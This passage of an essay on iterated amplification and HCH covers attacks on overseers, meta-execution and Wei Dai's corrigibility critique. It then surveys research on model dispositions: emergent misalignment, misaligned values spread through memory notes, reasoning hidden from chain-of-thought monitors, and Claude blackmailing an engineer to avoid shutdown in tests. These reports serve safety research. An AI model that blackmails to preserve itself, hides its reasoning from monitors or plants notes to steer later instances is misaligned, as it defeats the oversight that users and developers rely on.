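Under a time limit alone, each copy of Hugh can read whatever he likes in his fifteen minutes. Christiano also proposed limiting what each copy sees, so that no copy reads a whole question, because even a trustworthy person can be talked into things. This limit might also make a copy less likely to act on goals Hugh formed over his lifetime. If Hugh acts on his views about meat only when something reminds him of them, a copy who sees almost nothing may never be reminded.

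### Honest workers and bad arguments

Christiano starts with a group of copies of himself. He expects each copy to make an honest effort to help the group reach its goal and notice and correct mistakes. A copy might still go wrong by chance. He writes that he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn one day in a million. Combining several copies should make such failures much rarer.

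Other failures would affect every copy. Christiano uses *attack* to mean a sequence of messages that makes a worker stop cooperating. For example, an argument might convince a copy that he should sabotage the group's work. Ten copies shown the same argument would all be convinced, and a vote among them wouldn't help because they all share the flaw that makes it persuasive. *Security amplification* is the problem of combining workers into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

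In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), Saunders distinguished two kinds of worker. A *high-bandwidth overseer* has between fifteen minutes and a day, can read as much of the input as time allows, and mainly needs to be trying to be helpful. A *low-bandwidth overseer* may see only inputs from a fixed, finite set. Saunders warned that people tended to picture the first kind, find it plausible, and count Christiano's optimism as further evidence, although Christiano was most hopeful about the second kind.

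### Handling messages without reading them

Christiano's method for narrowing what a worker sees is called *meta-execution*. A message consists of a little text and some pointers to other messages or workers. A copy of Hugh can follow a pointer and read what it refers to, start a new worker, send a message, or reply, which ends his work. He can also put a pointer into a new message without following it.

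Suppose the question is which caterer in *red* offers the best value for the schools in *blue*, where *red* and *blue* are pointers. The first copy doesn't open either pointer. He asks other copies to find the cost per meal for each caterer in *red*, and then to compare the results. Much further down the tree, a copy receives the question "Is *green* less than *purple*?" He follows the two pointers, finds 3.10 and 3.40, and replies "yes". He doesn't know that these are prices, and he can't favour bean chilli because nothing on his screen mentions it.

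The scheme limits work by counting operations. The first worker might get a budget of a billion, and each message he reads or sends uses one. When he asks another worker a question, he hands over part of his budget, and anyone who runs out has to reply at once.

To explain why this might protect the workers, Christiano imagines one who fails whenever he reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Nobody knows about this weakness, so the phrase can't be filtered out. In meta-execution, the worker would receive something like "the sentence whose words are in *blue*", and separate copies would look at the individual words and report their meaning. Together they might understand the sentence without any of them reading the phrase. An attacker would then have to get the copies to write the phrase to each other, which the copies could make harder by choosing some of their wording at random.

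Christiano hoped such a system would behave this way, but he didn't claim to have shown that it works. He later added a note saying that meta-execution clearly can't solve the problem on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

### Measuring the simplest attack

The argument for security amplification can be put in terms of complexity. Let $k_A$ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and let $k_0$ be the complexity of the basic questions that nobody can usefully split any further. The hope is that

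$$k_0 < k_A$$

If so, the group can break any question of complexity $k_A$ or more into pieces, each too simple to contain an attack. The simplest attack on the group is then more complex than the simplest attack on one person. A group made of such groups should be even harder to attack, and so on.

To define complexity, Christiano imagines someone asking him to make up a question at random. He might type random characters, or think of something that happened to him. Half the time, he makes up a question, imagines the group working on it, and picks one of the subquestions that would come up. If this whole procedure produces the question $Q$ with probability $\mu(Q)$, then

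$$k(Q) = -\log \mu(Q)$$

Complexity is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A question he would produce once in 1,024 tries has a complexity of 10 bits, and each halving of that probability adds one bit.

The next step is to show that splitting a question makes it simpler. Suppose each question leads to $N$ subquestions, and that the subquestion $Q'$ could have come from any of the questions $Q_1, Q_2, \ldots$ Then

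$$\mu(Q') > \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \mu(Q_i)$$

The 2 is there because Christiano picks a subquestion only half the time. With 16 subquestions per question, $2N$ is 32, or $2^5$. If 32 equally likely questions could have led to $Q'$, their total probability is 32 times the probability of any one of them. This cancels the division by 32, so $Q'$ is no more complex than the question it came from. To keep complexity from rising, each subquestion must therefore leave out about 5 bits of information about the original. If 1,024 equally likely questions could have led to a subquestion, it leaves out 10 bits and is at least 5 bits less complex than the original.

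The Porto example has subquestions of both kinds. Thousands of people might want to know the rent for a two-bedroom flat in Porto, for many reasons, so that subquestion reveals little about Hugh's original question. But suppose the top copy asks, "Would I be as lonely in Porto as I was during my year abroad, if my parents stayed in England?" Anyone who reads this can guess nearly the whole original question. The subquestion discards too little information to pass Christiano's test, but Hugh's own experience is most useful for questions like this.

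Christiano was sure this wasn't the right definition and expected that people could improve on it. Also, the inequality shows only that pieces *can* be simpler, if someone splits the question in a way that discards enough.

### A hundred million questions

Christiano felt "pretty safe" assuming that $10^8$ random questions wouldn't contain an attack on a careful person who knew about the dangers. He felt "pretty unsafe" with numbers like $10^{30}$, and wasn't sure where in between attacks would start to appear. In bits, these figures are about 27 and 100.

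People could test the lower figure directly. Someone who wrote a question every 30 seconds for forty hours a week would produce about 200,000 a year, so ten people would produce two million. Christiano suspected that people who were actively looking for attacks would find them between 10 and 1,000 times as often as by random sampling. A year's work by ten people might then be worth between 20 million and 2 billion random questions. But even at the highest rate, $10^{30}$ questions would take them

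$$\frac{10^{30}}{2 \times 10^{9}} = 5 \times 10^{20} \text{ years}$$

Any confidence at the upper end would have to come from theory.

*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* translates the range from $10^8$ to $10^{30}$ into what a worker could see, which is between 10 and 38 words of typical English, or between 6 and 24 pixels of a coarse grey image. At the safe end of the range, where the limit is 10 words, the thirteen-word question "Which of five caterers offers the best value for a city's school lunches?" is already slightly too long for one copy of Hugh, even without any information about the caterers.

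### A goal that ordinary questions set off

These figures are about attacks that are hard to find. Hugh's views on meat are easy to set off, because any question about lunch may do it. Christiano's measure can show how easy. It also applies to *kinds* of question, where the complexity depends on how many random questions someone would have to draw before getting one of that kind. If one question in a hundred involves meat, the complexity is

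$$\log_2 100 \approx 6.6 \text{ bits}$$

This is far from 27. A slight bias towards bean chilli probably isn't an attack in Christiano's sense, since Hugh is still trying to help. But if he cared enough about meat to betray the group whenever the subject came up, $k_A$ would be at most 6.6 bits, and the basic questions would have to be simpler still.

Christiano accepts this kind of limit. He thinks security amplification probably can't help if a worker fails on a phrase as common as "one more", because that worker wasn't secure enough to begin with. The method is a way of removing rare weaknesses from someone who is already sound in ordinary situations. It therefore starts from the same assumption as the argument about Som and his pages of text, that the individual worker can be trusted.

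Narrow inputs can still keep a copy from acting on his convictions, which short working times can't do. The copy who compared 3.10 with 3.40 had as much conviction as any other Hugh but no way to act on it. To help a particular firm win, he would have needed to know which number belonged to it.

However, one copy has to decide whether "value" includes health, and another has to answer "Are beans healthier than chicken?" That question is only five words long, so it fits any limit in Saunders's range, and Hugh settled on his answer twenty years ago. When an answer rests on an intuition that nobody can break down further, Christiano suggests asking many variations of the question. This would remove the effects of a particular wording, but Hugh's preference would presumably persist, leading him to favour lentils over pork as well.

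A finite set of inputs is also easier to inspect. One could fill in Saunders's lookup table by recording the person's response to every input. At 30 seconds each, $10^8$ responses would take about 833,000 hours, or a year's work for a little over 400 people. Others could then check the table's answers about beans before anyone relied on it. They would catch a plainly dishonest answer, but they might well miss "beans are healthier" because it is a reasonable thing to believe.

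### The translator who sees one word

Narrow inputs keep people from using some of what they know, a problem Wei Dai first illustrated with translation. A translator has learned from many thousands of sentences and can't write down most of what she knows, so the only way to use that knowledge is to give her a sentence to translate. If she sees only the word "bank", she can list its meanings but can't tell which one the writer meant.

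Christiano agreed and proposed breaking tasks up anyway. No worker would see the whole sentence, so the translation would get worse. After enough rounds of splitting, the system might have no knowledge of French and be able only to suggest that the user consult a dictionary. In effect, this replaces the original person with what Christiano called an *impoverished overseer*, who can respond only to the billion most common questions. He hoped that enough copies of this overseer could still form a system as capable as anyone wanted, and that the system could relearn French from outside sources.

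In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Wei Dai argued that the workers would lose their sense of what it means to help someone, along with their French. People learn both and can't fully put either into words. Christiano's approach depends on that sense of helping because it requires the workers to be corrigible.

Wei Dai tried to describe what he does when he is being helpful. He builds a picture of the other person from everything he knows about them and about people in general, to help him work out what they meant. Then he looks for something to do that balances the request against the person's values and, most importantly, leaves them in control. He has little idea how he does much of this. He thought that someone who saw only fragments of a request would take it too literally and often wouldn't realize it was ambiguous.

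This is the same feature of amortized optimization that makes stored goals hard to remove. A person can use what he has learned without being able to inspect it, as long as he meets the kind of situation he learned it from. The copy of Hugh who warned against Porto remembered his lonely year because the question was about living somewhere without speaking the language. If he had been asked "Does *red* speak *blue*?", he would have written "no" without thinking of that year.

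Wei Dai asked Christiano to show how narrow workers would understand a deliberately ambiguous sentence about unruly pupils, some of whom "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds". In Christiano's sketch, workers find one reading by trying every way of cutting the sentence in two, asking other workers what each half could mean, and then asking how plausible the combined meanings are. Christiano thought that to find the other reading Wei Dai had in mind, the workers might need to search a very large database for similar constructions, or go through nearby meanings that the writer could have confused with the first. A fluent reader might notice both readings in a few seconds or might miss one, but either way would be using years of practice that the narrow workers can't draw on.

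Saunders suggested that AI researchers could train the workers to spot such ambiguities. Wei Dai replied that if the workers can't use their own sense of what people mean, they are only "human transistors" carrying out a mechanical procedure that one might as well run on a computer. He wished that Christiano had written a post with a warning in big letters telling readers to throw out their old intuitions, because the individual workers would lack human values and common sense. Saunders also concluded that, instead of AI learning to reason from humans, people would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the AI would learn from that.

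### Replies to Wei Dai

Christiano awarded Wei Dai's post $5,000 in a contest for criticisms of his approach. He called it a reasonable but not decisive objection to his best guess about how amplification could work.

His main reply was that the first workers don't need to be good at helping. He hoped to find a small *core* of reasoning that would become more competent as more copies were combined, without starting to work against the user. The core could begin with very little skill at understanding people or noticing ambiguity, and acquire that skill later from books, data and conversations.

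Wei Dai saw two problems with learning from outside. If the workers contribute only the ability to follow literal instructions, it is unclear why this would be better than using machine learning directly. The system would also have to learn about helpfulness from people, which would bring back the original difficulty, because a long exchange might corrupt the person it was learning from and a short one wouldn't contain enough information.

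It is also uncertain whether such a core could become competent at all. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky doubted that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel. Those people could at least read a whole page, so workers limited to ten words would have an even harder time.

Christiano gave two answers to the question about transistors. First, iterated amplification could train a model to approximate, at a practical speed, a procedure that is correct but exponentially slow. Second, people with small inputs could do a lot that nobody knows how to program. He thought the first advantage mattered more, and it doesn't require people. If his approach worked, he put the chance that it would use an explicit procedure instead of habits learned from a person at about 50%. In that case Hugh would not be in the tree,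 so his forty years of experience would not affect it for better or worse.

#### Meaning well and doing well

Christiano also replied that avoiding bad intentions is easier than serving someone well. Wei Dai had imagined asking an AI to make some money, and the AI secretly hacking into a bank because it didn't know that its user would object. Christiano considered this a mistake that a competent system would probably avoid. The AI would be incorrigible if it kept the hacking secret *because* it knew that the user would otherwise step in. Incorrigibility would therefore require a deliberate act, and Christiano thought such acts were much easier to rule out than every possible misunderstanding.

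Saunders made a similar distinction between *intent corrigibility*, which means not trying to bring about bad outcomes, and *consequence corrigibility*, which means being competent enough that things turn out well. He thought amplification needed a guarantee only for the first. Unlike Christiano, he considered the bank example a failure of intent, because the AI had made a rough model of the user's morals and then pushed too hard to do well by it. If two people who know the approach this well disagree about such a simple case, we should not expect a worker who sees only ten words to get it right.

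Christiano gave a better example. It takes great skill to judge which permanent agreements are good, but very little to see that an agreement binding all your future behaviour is a big deal and that you should ask first. Another participant wasn't reassured, and described a friend who took clever replies on slips of paper to his dates and read them when he got stuck. You can tell him to stop, but it is very hard to explain what is wrong in a way that also prevents similar mistakes. Christiano accepted that people have a lot of knowledge that is hard to explain, but he doubted that an AI needs it to be safe, because he expected well-meant mistakes to be catastrophic only rarely.

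#### Preparing the worker beforehand

Saunders also pointed out that nothing limits how much thinking people do before the tree starts. Besides writing a manual like Bob's, they could test each worker with questions designed to trip him up. He argued that the relevant question is whether a community of researchers with plenty of time could train someone to spot an ambiguity with the help of assistants, not whether someone would spot it in fifteen minutes.

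Like the symmetry objection, this sensible reply relies on the fact that a worker arrives with the results of earlier work. If a month of careful training can make him reliably look for ambiguity, twenty years of conviction can presumably make him reliably favour beans.

### How much should Hugh see?

With wide inputs, Hugh can use everything he has learned, including what he learned in the slaughterhouse. Narrowing the inputs prevents him from using much of that, along with the tact and common sense that were the reason for asking a person.

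They don't keep out good and bad equally, though. A person can favour beans after seeing one word on the screen. Noticing that the cheapest menu contains nothing a child with coeliac disease can eat requires seeing the menu and the list of pupils, and having some idea of why anyone is asking. An ambitious plan to end meat-eating would need even more context. A narrow tree would therefore probably stop large schemes but leave small prejudices, and it would make it much harder for any copy to notice that something was wrong.

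Good intentions can also be lost in the wording of a question. Christiano warned against asking "What is the fastest way to make the user some toast?" on its own, because whoever answers has no reason to consider whether the user would like that way of making toast, or could stop it. He suggested asking for the fastest way to make toast *corrigibly*, or also asking for the pros and cons. The person asking has to know to do this, and Christiano said it takes more than "being sensible". The person answering also has to know what "corrigibly" means, and Wei Dai thought that knowledge would be lost.

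Saunders wasn't sure that any width would make a tree both safe and useful. Wide trees also contain more copies, so there are more chances for one to be corrupted and pass the corruption on. He thought a wide tree might still be worth using for limited tasks and a limited time, if nothing better was ready.

A commenter on *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* suggested combining the two by having a wide tree design the core of reasoning for a narrow one. A tree of $10^{20}$ copies might be almost certain to become corrupted, while one of $10^{15}$ might not and might still be large enough to design the core. The objection was that a corrupted tree could hide the corrupting message in its design, where it would reach the people checking it. Limiting the size of the wide tree makes this less likely, but it doesn't remove Hugh's views on meat, which the first copy already holds,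 so a core he designed might well include a rule that beans are good value.

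## What short answers reveal about a model's stored dispositions

Suppose a language model takes Hugh's place in the tree and gets the question about the five caterers. The developer starts a fresh *instance* of the model, which has no record of any other conversation. This instance has the question, any subanswers that come back, and its *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusted. Every instance has the same weights, just as every copy of Hugh has the same forty years of experience.

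The work done beforehand is even more lopsided for a model than for Hugh. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, and writing $n$ tokens takes about $2Nn$. If the model trained on ten trillion tokens and its answer is a thousand tokens long, the ratio is

$$\frac{6ND}{2Nn} = \frac{3D}{n} = \frac{3 \times 10^{13}}{10^{3}} = 3 \times 10^{10}$$

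That is a ratio of thirty billion to one, while Hugh's waking life was only about 700,000 times as long as his task. But most of the training went into grammar, geography and so on, so we can't tell from this ratio whether the model has any leanings about school lunches, and would have to ask it questions to find out.

### Notes left for later instances

Some models also have a second store. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* distinguishes the working memory a model uses within one task from *long-term memory*, which persists across many tasks. Long-term memory might be a folder of text notes, a bank of internal values that people can't read, or a codebase that many instances work on. A developer could also retrain the model every few days on its recent work, which would store the memory in the weights.

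A model instance with access to long-term memory could write "avoid the second caterer", and ten thousand later instances might read it. HCH has no such memory, so a copy of Hugh can't pass on his dislike of a misspelled brochure unless he puts it in his reply.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, worries that an aim that was rare when the developer released a model could become common through the notes its instances leave, even if every test before release found no problem. An instance that wants to influence the future has a reason to leave notes that make later instances want the same thing, while instances without that aim have no reason to leave notes against it. In Redwood's example, an instance occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems and secretly writes a note encouraging later instances to do something about it.

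Redwood Research calls this risk speculative and had seen no clear example of it. The developer can also wipe the memory, divide it into separate banks, or run some instances without any. This makes the model forgetful again, like an HCH node, but doesn't change its weights. In the experiments below, no notes pass from one question to the next, so anything the answers have in common comes from the weights or the prompt.

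### Bad advice about one subject

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues showed that a small amount of training on one task can change how a model behaves on unrelated ones. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. Then they asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about a fifth of its answers were *misaligned*, meaning they went badly against what its developers and users would want. These included claims that AI should enslave humanity.

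In a second version of the training examples, users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Models trained on this version also learned to write insecure code, but they didn't show the wider change. That change therefore seems to have come from training the model to be the kind of assistant that would secretly give people bad code.

Later work found the same effect after training on other subjects. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three models, each trained on a narrow set of harmful advice about medicine, finance or sports. Each model answered each of 168 questions outside its subject eight times. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%.

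The paper also measured how the training changed each model's preference between two fixed replies. Let $b$ be a misaligned reply to some question and $g$ an aligned reply to the same question. In its simplest form, the measure is

$$\Delta S = \log\frac{p_{\text{after}}(b)}{p_{\text{after}}(g)} - \log\frac{p_{\text{before}}(b)}{p_{\text{before}}(g)}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to a reply. A positive $\Delta S$ means that training moved the model towards the misaligned reply. This happened in 149 of 150 comparisons, which covered 50 pairs of replies for each of the three models. The medical model had written the replies, yet the finance model moved slightly further towards the misaligned ones than the medical model did. However, the researchers had picked these pairs from the medical model's output. On ten further pairs the shifts were smaller, though still positive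 for nine of the ten in each model.

#### Would a vote remove it?

All of these models still gave aligned answers most of the time. If the misaligned answers came at random, a majority vote of three instances would cut the medical model's misalignment rate from 26.8% to about 17.7%.

But some questions seem to draw far more misaligned answers than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect is broad but uneven. If a third of the questions drew misaligned answers 80% of the time and the rest never did, the vote would raise the overall rate from about 27% to 29.9%. Voting had the same weakness with copies of Hugh.

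Zhang and colleagues could also use the model's activations as it read a question before the narrow training to partly predict how it would respond after the training. This suggests that the disposition depended partly on what the model had already learned. They also tried several schedules for the narrow training, but none produced a model that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

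Researchers can compare a model with a copy from before it was finetuned, but they have no copy of Hugh from before his summer in the slaughterhouse. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that comparing a model's internal activations before and after narrow finetuning reveals traces of what it was trained on. The 33 models in the study included six with emergent misalignment and one that had acquired a preference for cats by training on sequences of numbers.

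### Learning from giving advice

Better dispositions can carry over too. Anthropic had found that models from many companies sometimes did seriously unethical things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the model on three staged temptations: to blackmail someone, to sabotage research and to frame someone for a crime.

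| Additional training | Amount (tokens) | Gave in to the temptations |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with better reasoning about why | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising people who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Surprisingly, training Claude on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining temptations almost identical to those in the tests hardly helped (second row). For the third row, Kutasov and colleagues generated the examples with extra instructions about honesty and respect for rules, then removed the instructions before training. In these examples, the AI was more likely to discuss its values instead of just ignoring the temptation.

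The last row matters most for the symmetry objection. In those examples a *user* has the dilemma, and Claude only gives advice in a conversation. In the tests, Claude had tools, a pile of emails and a goal to achieve. Training on single conversations therefore changed what it did in the middle of a longer job. Most of the effect came from the quality of the advice. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, the model gave in 19% of the time.

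Training a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. In another experiment, it cut the model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many showed an AI getting through a difficult conversation calmly. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior scores well.

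Kutasov and colleagues point out that these results don't cover every situation where Claude might do harm. A good score can also mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The doctor who feared complaints showed the same difference between a habit and something deeper, but only in a clinic with video appointments.

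#### How often does training carry over?

In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another team at Anthropic was less optimistic. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts can be reconciled, since it's quite possible that most alignment training carries over badly but that trying many datasets can find some that carries over well. Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of training data, and the advice set was the best they found. Their table also contains a failure of the kind Lindsey describes, in which 10,000 good examples barely helped even on very similar tests.

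Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide more evidence for the second half of that in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents search for training methods against ten known problems, including deception and *sycophancy* (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Again, these methods were the best found in a search, and the search covered only problems that researchers already knew how to measure.

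#### Which character is answering

A model's dispositions also depend on who the prompt says it is. Kutasov and colleagues varied the AI's name in one test story, and Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the AI wasn't called Claude. They think the model then falls back on what it learned about AI characters from science fiction. Even Claude Opus 4.5 gave somewhat different answers about its beliefs when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think.

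In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist went further for fun. He gave Claude 4 Opus a prompt that said the year was 2028 and implied that the model was a misaligned superintelligence. Claude played the part tenaciously. This was one person's creative writing exercise, but it fits the result of the test with the names.

Hugh can also play a role, but addressing his copy as Martin doesn't make it less honest. In a tree of model nodes, though, the wording of a subquestion may partly determine which character's values shape the answer. A developer could use this to bring out the better character in every node, but results for "Claude" might not apply to a node whose prompt gives it another role.

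### Choices that fit one ranking

The experiments so far mostly count bad answers. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), looked for something closer to a set of values. They gave models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred, one pair at a time. Then they checked whether a single score for each outcome could account for all the choices. In the model they fitted, outcome $x$ has an average score $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$, and the chance of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

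$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two outcomes with equal scores give a 50% chance, and the chance rises towards 100% as the gap between the scores grows.

Separate instances made these choices without knowing about each other, yet a single set of scores fitted the choices quite well, and it fitted those of more capable models better. If the preferences were noise, many would be circular, with the model preferring a new hospital to a new library, the library to a swimming pool, and the pool to the hospital. So instances that share only weights and a prompt format can choose as if from one ranking, without storing the ranking as a list.

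Critics doubt that such answers measure values at all. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found that models' answers to surveys of cultural values changed a good deal with how the question was presented. Steering the models with prompts had erratic effects, and a model's answers on some cultural topics poorly predicted its answers on others.

A forced choice can be weak evidence of a preference. Someone who doesn't care whether the office buys blue or black pens will still pick one if he has to, and may pick blue every time because it is listed first. Averaging over both orders removes that bias, but it doesn't correct for the lack of an "I don't mind" option.

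The critics' results are a strong reason not to infer precise values from a model's choices, such as how many libraries it thinks a hospital is worth. They are weaker evidence against a stored disposition of some kind. The nodes in a tree would usually get their questions in one fixed format, so a preference that appears only in that format would still appear in every node and bias the ranking of the caterers each time.

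### What can go into a one-word answer

An observer who knows that Hugh has four minutes knows roughly how much thinking he can do. The length of a model's answer is a much less reliable guide to how much thinking produced it. A reply of "the third one" might come from a simple association with the word "beans", or from an unwritten comparison of all five menus.

Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied what affects a model's ability to solve problems without a *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. They found that this ability improves when the model has lower *perplexity* after its initial training on text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

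$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

A model that gives each correct token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were always guessing among eight equally likely options. Developers keep lowering perplexity, so they should expect models to do more reasoning without writing it down. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that supports this. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without visible reasoning much better than earlier Claude models.

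Some design changes have the same effect. Millidge doubted that a network could search internally, because each input passes through a fixed number of layers. A *looped* transformer sends each input through some of the same layers repeatedly, which allows more steps before the first word of the answer. draganover notes that GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer.

These findings weaken the local-computation argument for models in two ways. First, limiting the length of a node's answer only loosely limits its thinking. Second, lower perplexity comes from the initial training, so part of the improvement is work done beforehand, as it was in the chess network that played strongly without a search. However, being able to think silently about caterers doesn't give a model an aim. The findings concern how much thinking could go on behind a short answer, and they don't show that models use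 that capacity for purposes of their own.

### A tilt is not yet a plan

A model has a *disposition* if it tends to answer a certain kind of question in a certain way. Pursuing a *long-range goal* across tasks requires more than a disposition, because separate instances would have to do different things toward the same end, as Hugh's copies would if they wanted a particular firm to win.

Short answers are fairly good evidence of a model's dispositions. The model trained on bad medical advice gives misaligned answers on many subjects, but no answer depends on another instance having completed its share of a task. Mazeika and colleagues found choices that fit a single ranking of outcomes, but choosing between two imaginary outcomes does nothing to bring either about.

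Claude's blackmail comes closest to a goal. In one test, the model has the job of serving American interests and learns from emails that an engineer who is having an affair is about to shut it down. In some runs, it reasons that a shutdown would stop it from doing its job, and it threatens to expose him. The model is following a plan, but the willingness to use blackmail is all that came from its weights, since the prompt supplied the aim, which ended with the test.

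For a tree of model nodes, the evidence for the small dangers is therefore stronger than the evidence for the large ones. A hundred instances that each lean towards beans will together choose beans many times. An experimenter could test for the larger danger by training a preference for one firm into a model and then questioning separate instances about it, but none of these experiments did so.

### Can short tasks teach long aims?

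Perhaps models trained mostly on short tasks never acquire long-term goals. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, defended a similar view in his debate with Christiano. He suggested that developers would mostly train systems on short-term goals, and would then only need to make sure the systems didn't develop a long-term one by accident.

Barak also thought that long plans are less useful than chess suggests. A chess player can give up a queen for an advantage many moves later, but a business that gives up profit for growth still has to make measurable progress along the way. In a chaotic world, a simple rule may also beat an elaborate plan. An earlier draft of his argument cited cockroaches and crocodiles, simple species that have lasted a very long time. If Barak is right, a long-range aim would help a model little during training, so training would put little pressure on it to develop one.

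Christiano thought it plausible that developers could keep models focused on short-term goals, but he wasn't convinced it would be easy, because current training methods are crude. He put the risk of trouble at 10 to 20%, well below the 80 or 90% that more pessimistic people expect. He also found talk of a model's "goal" quite slippery. Carlsmith's point about time limits is another reply to Barak. Training discourages a longer-term aim only when the aim makes the short answer worse, which often won't happen.

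Next-token prediction is also a problem for Barak's side. It is the shortest training task, but it uses text by and about people with very long-range aims. To predict well what someone patiently seeking revenge or founding a religion will do next, a model has to represent what that person wants. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude's blackmail came largely from this training, because its safety training at the time consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and didn't adequately cover situations where it had to act on its own. So a model can learn to *imitate* long-range aims from very short tasks. It is much less clear whether the model then has such an aim when nobody has asked it to play a character.

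Reinforcement learning may add another route. Højmark and Newman report that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will shape future models (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, 2026). Their best guess is that this habit grew out of elaborate reasoning about tests and rewards. The model seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted.

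Aims might also grow after training if a model keeps learning on the job, since some jobs last for weeks and reward planning ahead. A model might also reflect on its many small dispositions and replace them with one broad principle that seems to explain them, which the alignment researcher Richard Ngo calls *value systematization*. People do this when they start from ordinary decency and become utilitarians. An instance with no long-term memory loses any such principle when the conversation ends, while one with memory can save it for other instances. Barak's view is therefore most plausible for nodes that forget everything, as HCH nodes do, and least plausible for models that learn from their own work.

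Barak himself considered it an open technical question how far long-term goals can emerge from short-term training, and whether developers can prevent this without making the model worse at its short tasks. A direct test would train one copy of a model on tasks of a few minutes and another on tasks of several days, then ask separate instances of each the questions about the favoured firm. If only instances of the copy trained on longer tasks managed to play different roles for the same end, that would support Barak. If instances of both did, training on short tasks would be much less reassuring.

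## Whether trust in people can be carried over to models

HCH seemed safe mainly because of who its workers were. That reason doesn't apply to a tree of model nodes, because Hugh isn't in it. Anyone who replaces him with a model needs equally good grounds for trusting the model.

### Why anyone would trust Hugh

Suppose a city council wants a tree to handle its food contracts and has to decide whom to copy. It interviews forty candidates and chooses Hugh. He has a track record: he kept the accounts of a school kitchen for eleven years and once reported his own manager for accepting gifts from a supplier. The councillors also grew up among people much like him, so they can guess what he would do in situations his record doesn't cover. They are fairly sure, for example, that he'd hand in a wallet he found on a train, though none of them has seen him find one. They can also spend a month explaining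 the job to him before anyone copies him.

These are good reasons to trust him with the accounts of another school kitchen, but weaker reasons to trust a copy of him in an HCH tree, because nobody has ever been in that position. Wei Dai wrote about such *human safety problems* in two posts from December 2018, listed on LessWrong under *Human-AI Safety*. Machine learning systems often work well on inputs like those they trained on and fail on others, and he saw no reason to expect human values to be different. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a description of a human as "a really badly designed AI with a convoluted architecture that nobody understands". On this view, people are safe only in the sense that they have passed certain tests on a very narrow range of inputs.

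One of Wei Dai's examples is a computer game that turns out to have evolved creatures who seem sentient. He asked whether the player may switch it off, and whether it matters if she saves it first but never means to restart it, or if an identical copy is running on the same computer. He doubted that anyone's instincts are a reliable guide to such questions, because they developed in such different circumstances. He also worried that a helpful AI could give people power faster than their moral development could keep up, or produce wrong but extremely persuasive arguments. Deliberate manipulation might be worse, because manipulating people is easier than protecting them from it. A manipulator only has to check whether the victim has changed his mind, while a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information.

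One commenter trusted gut feelings more than Wei Dai did, because they stop people from committing mass murder in the name of a grand theory. Another pointed out that explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from the one people evolved in. Wei Dai partly agreed, and came to see instinct and reasoning as checks on each other. But both can be wrong in the same direction, and he suggested that other people had exploited this in Nazism and cults.

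Christiano accepted that people behave badly in some situations, and replied that they have two roles in his scheme. As users, they would have the same weaknesses whatever system they used. They also train the system's reasoning, and the scheme can work only if it can handle their weaknesses in that role. Hugh has this second role in the tree. His weaknesses probably matter little when he compares five caterers, but they could matter a lot if somebody asks the tree what to do about the creatures in the game.

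### What a training run supplies

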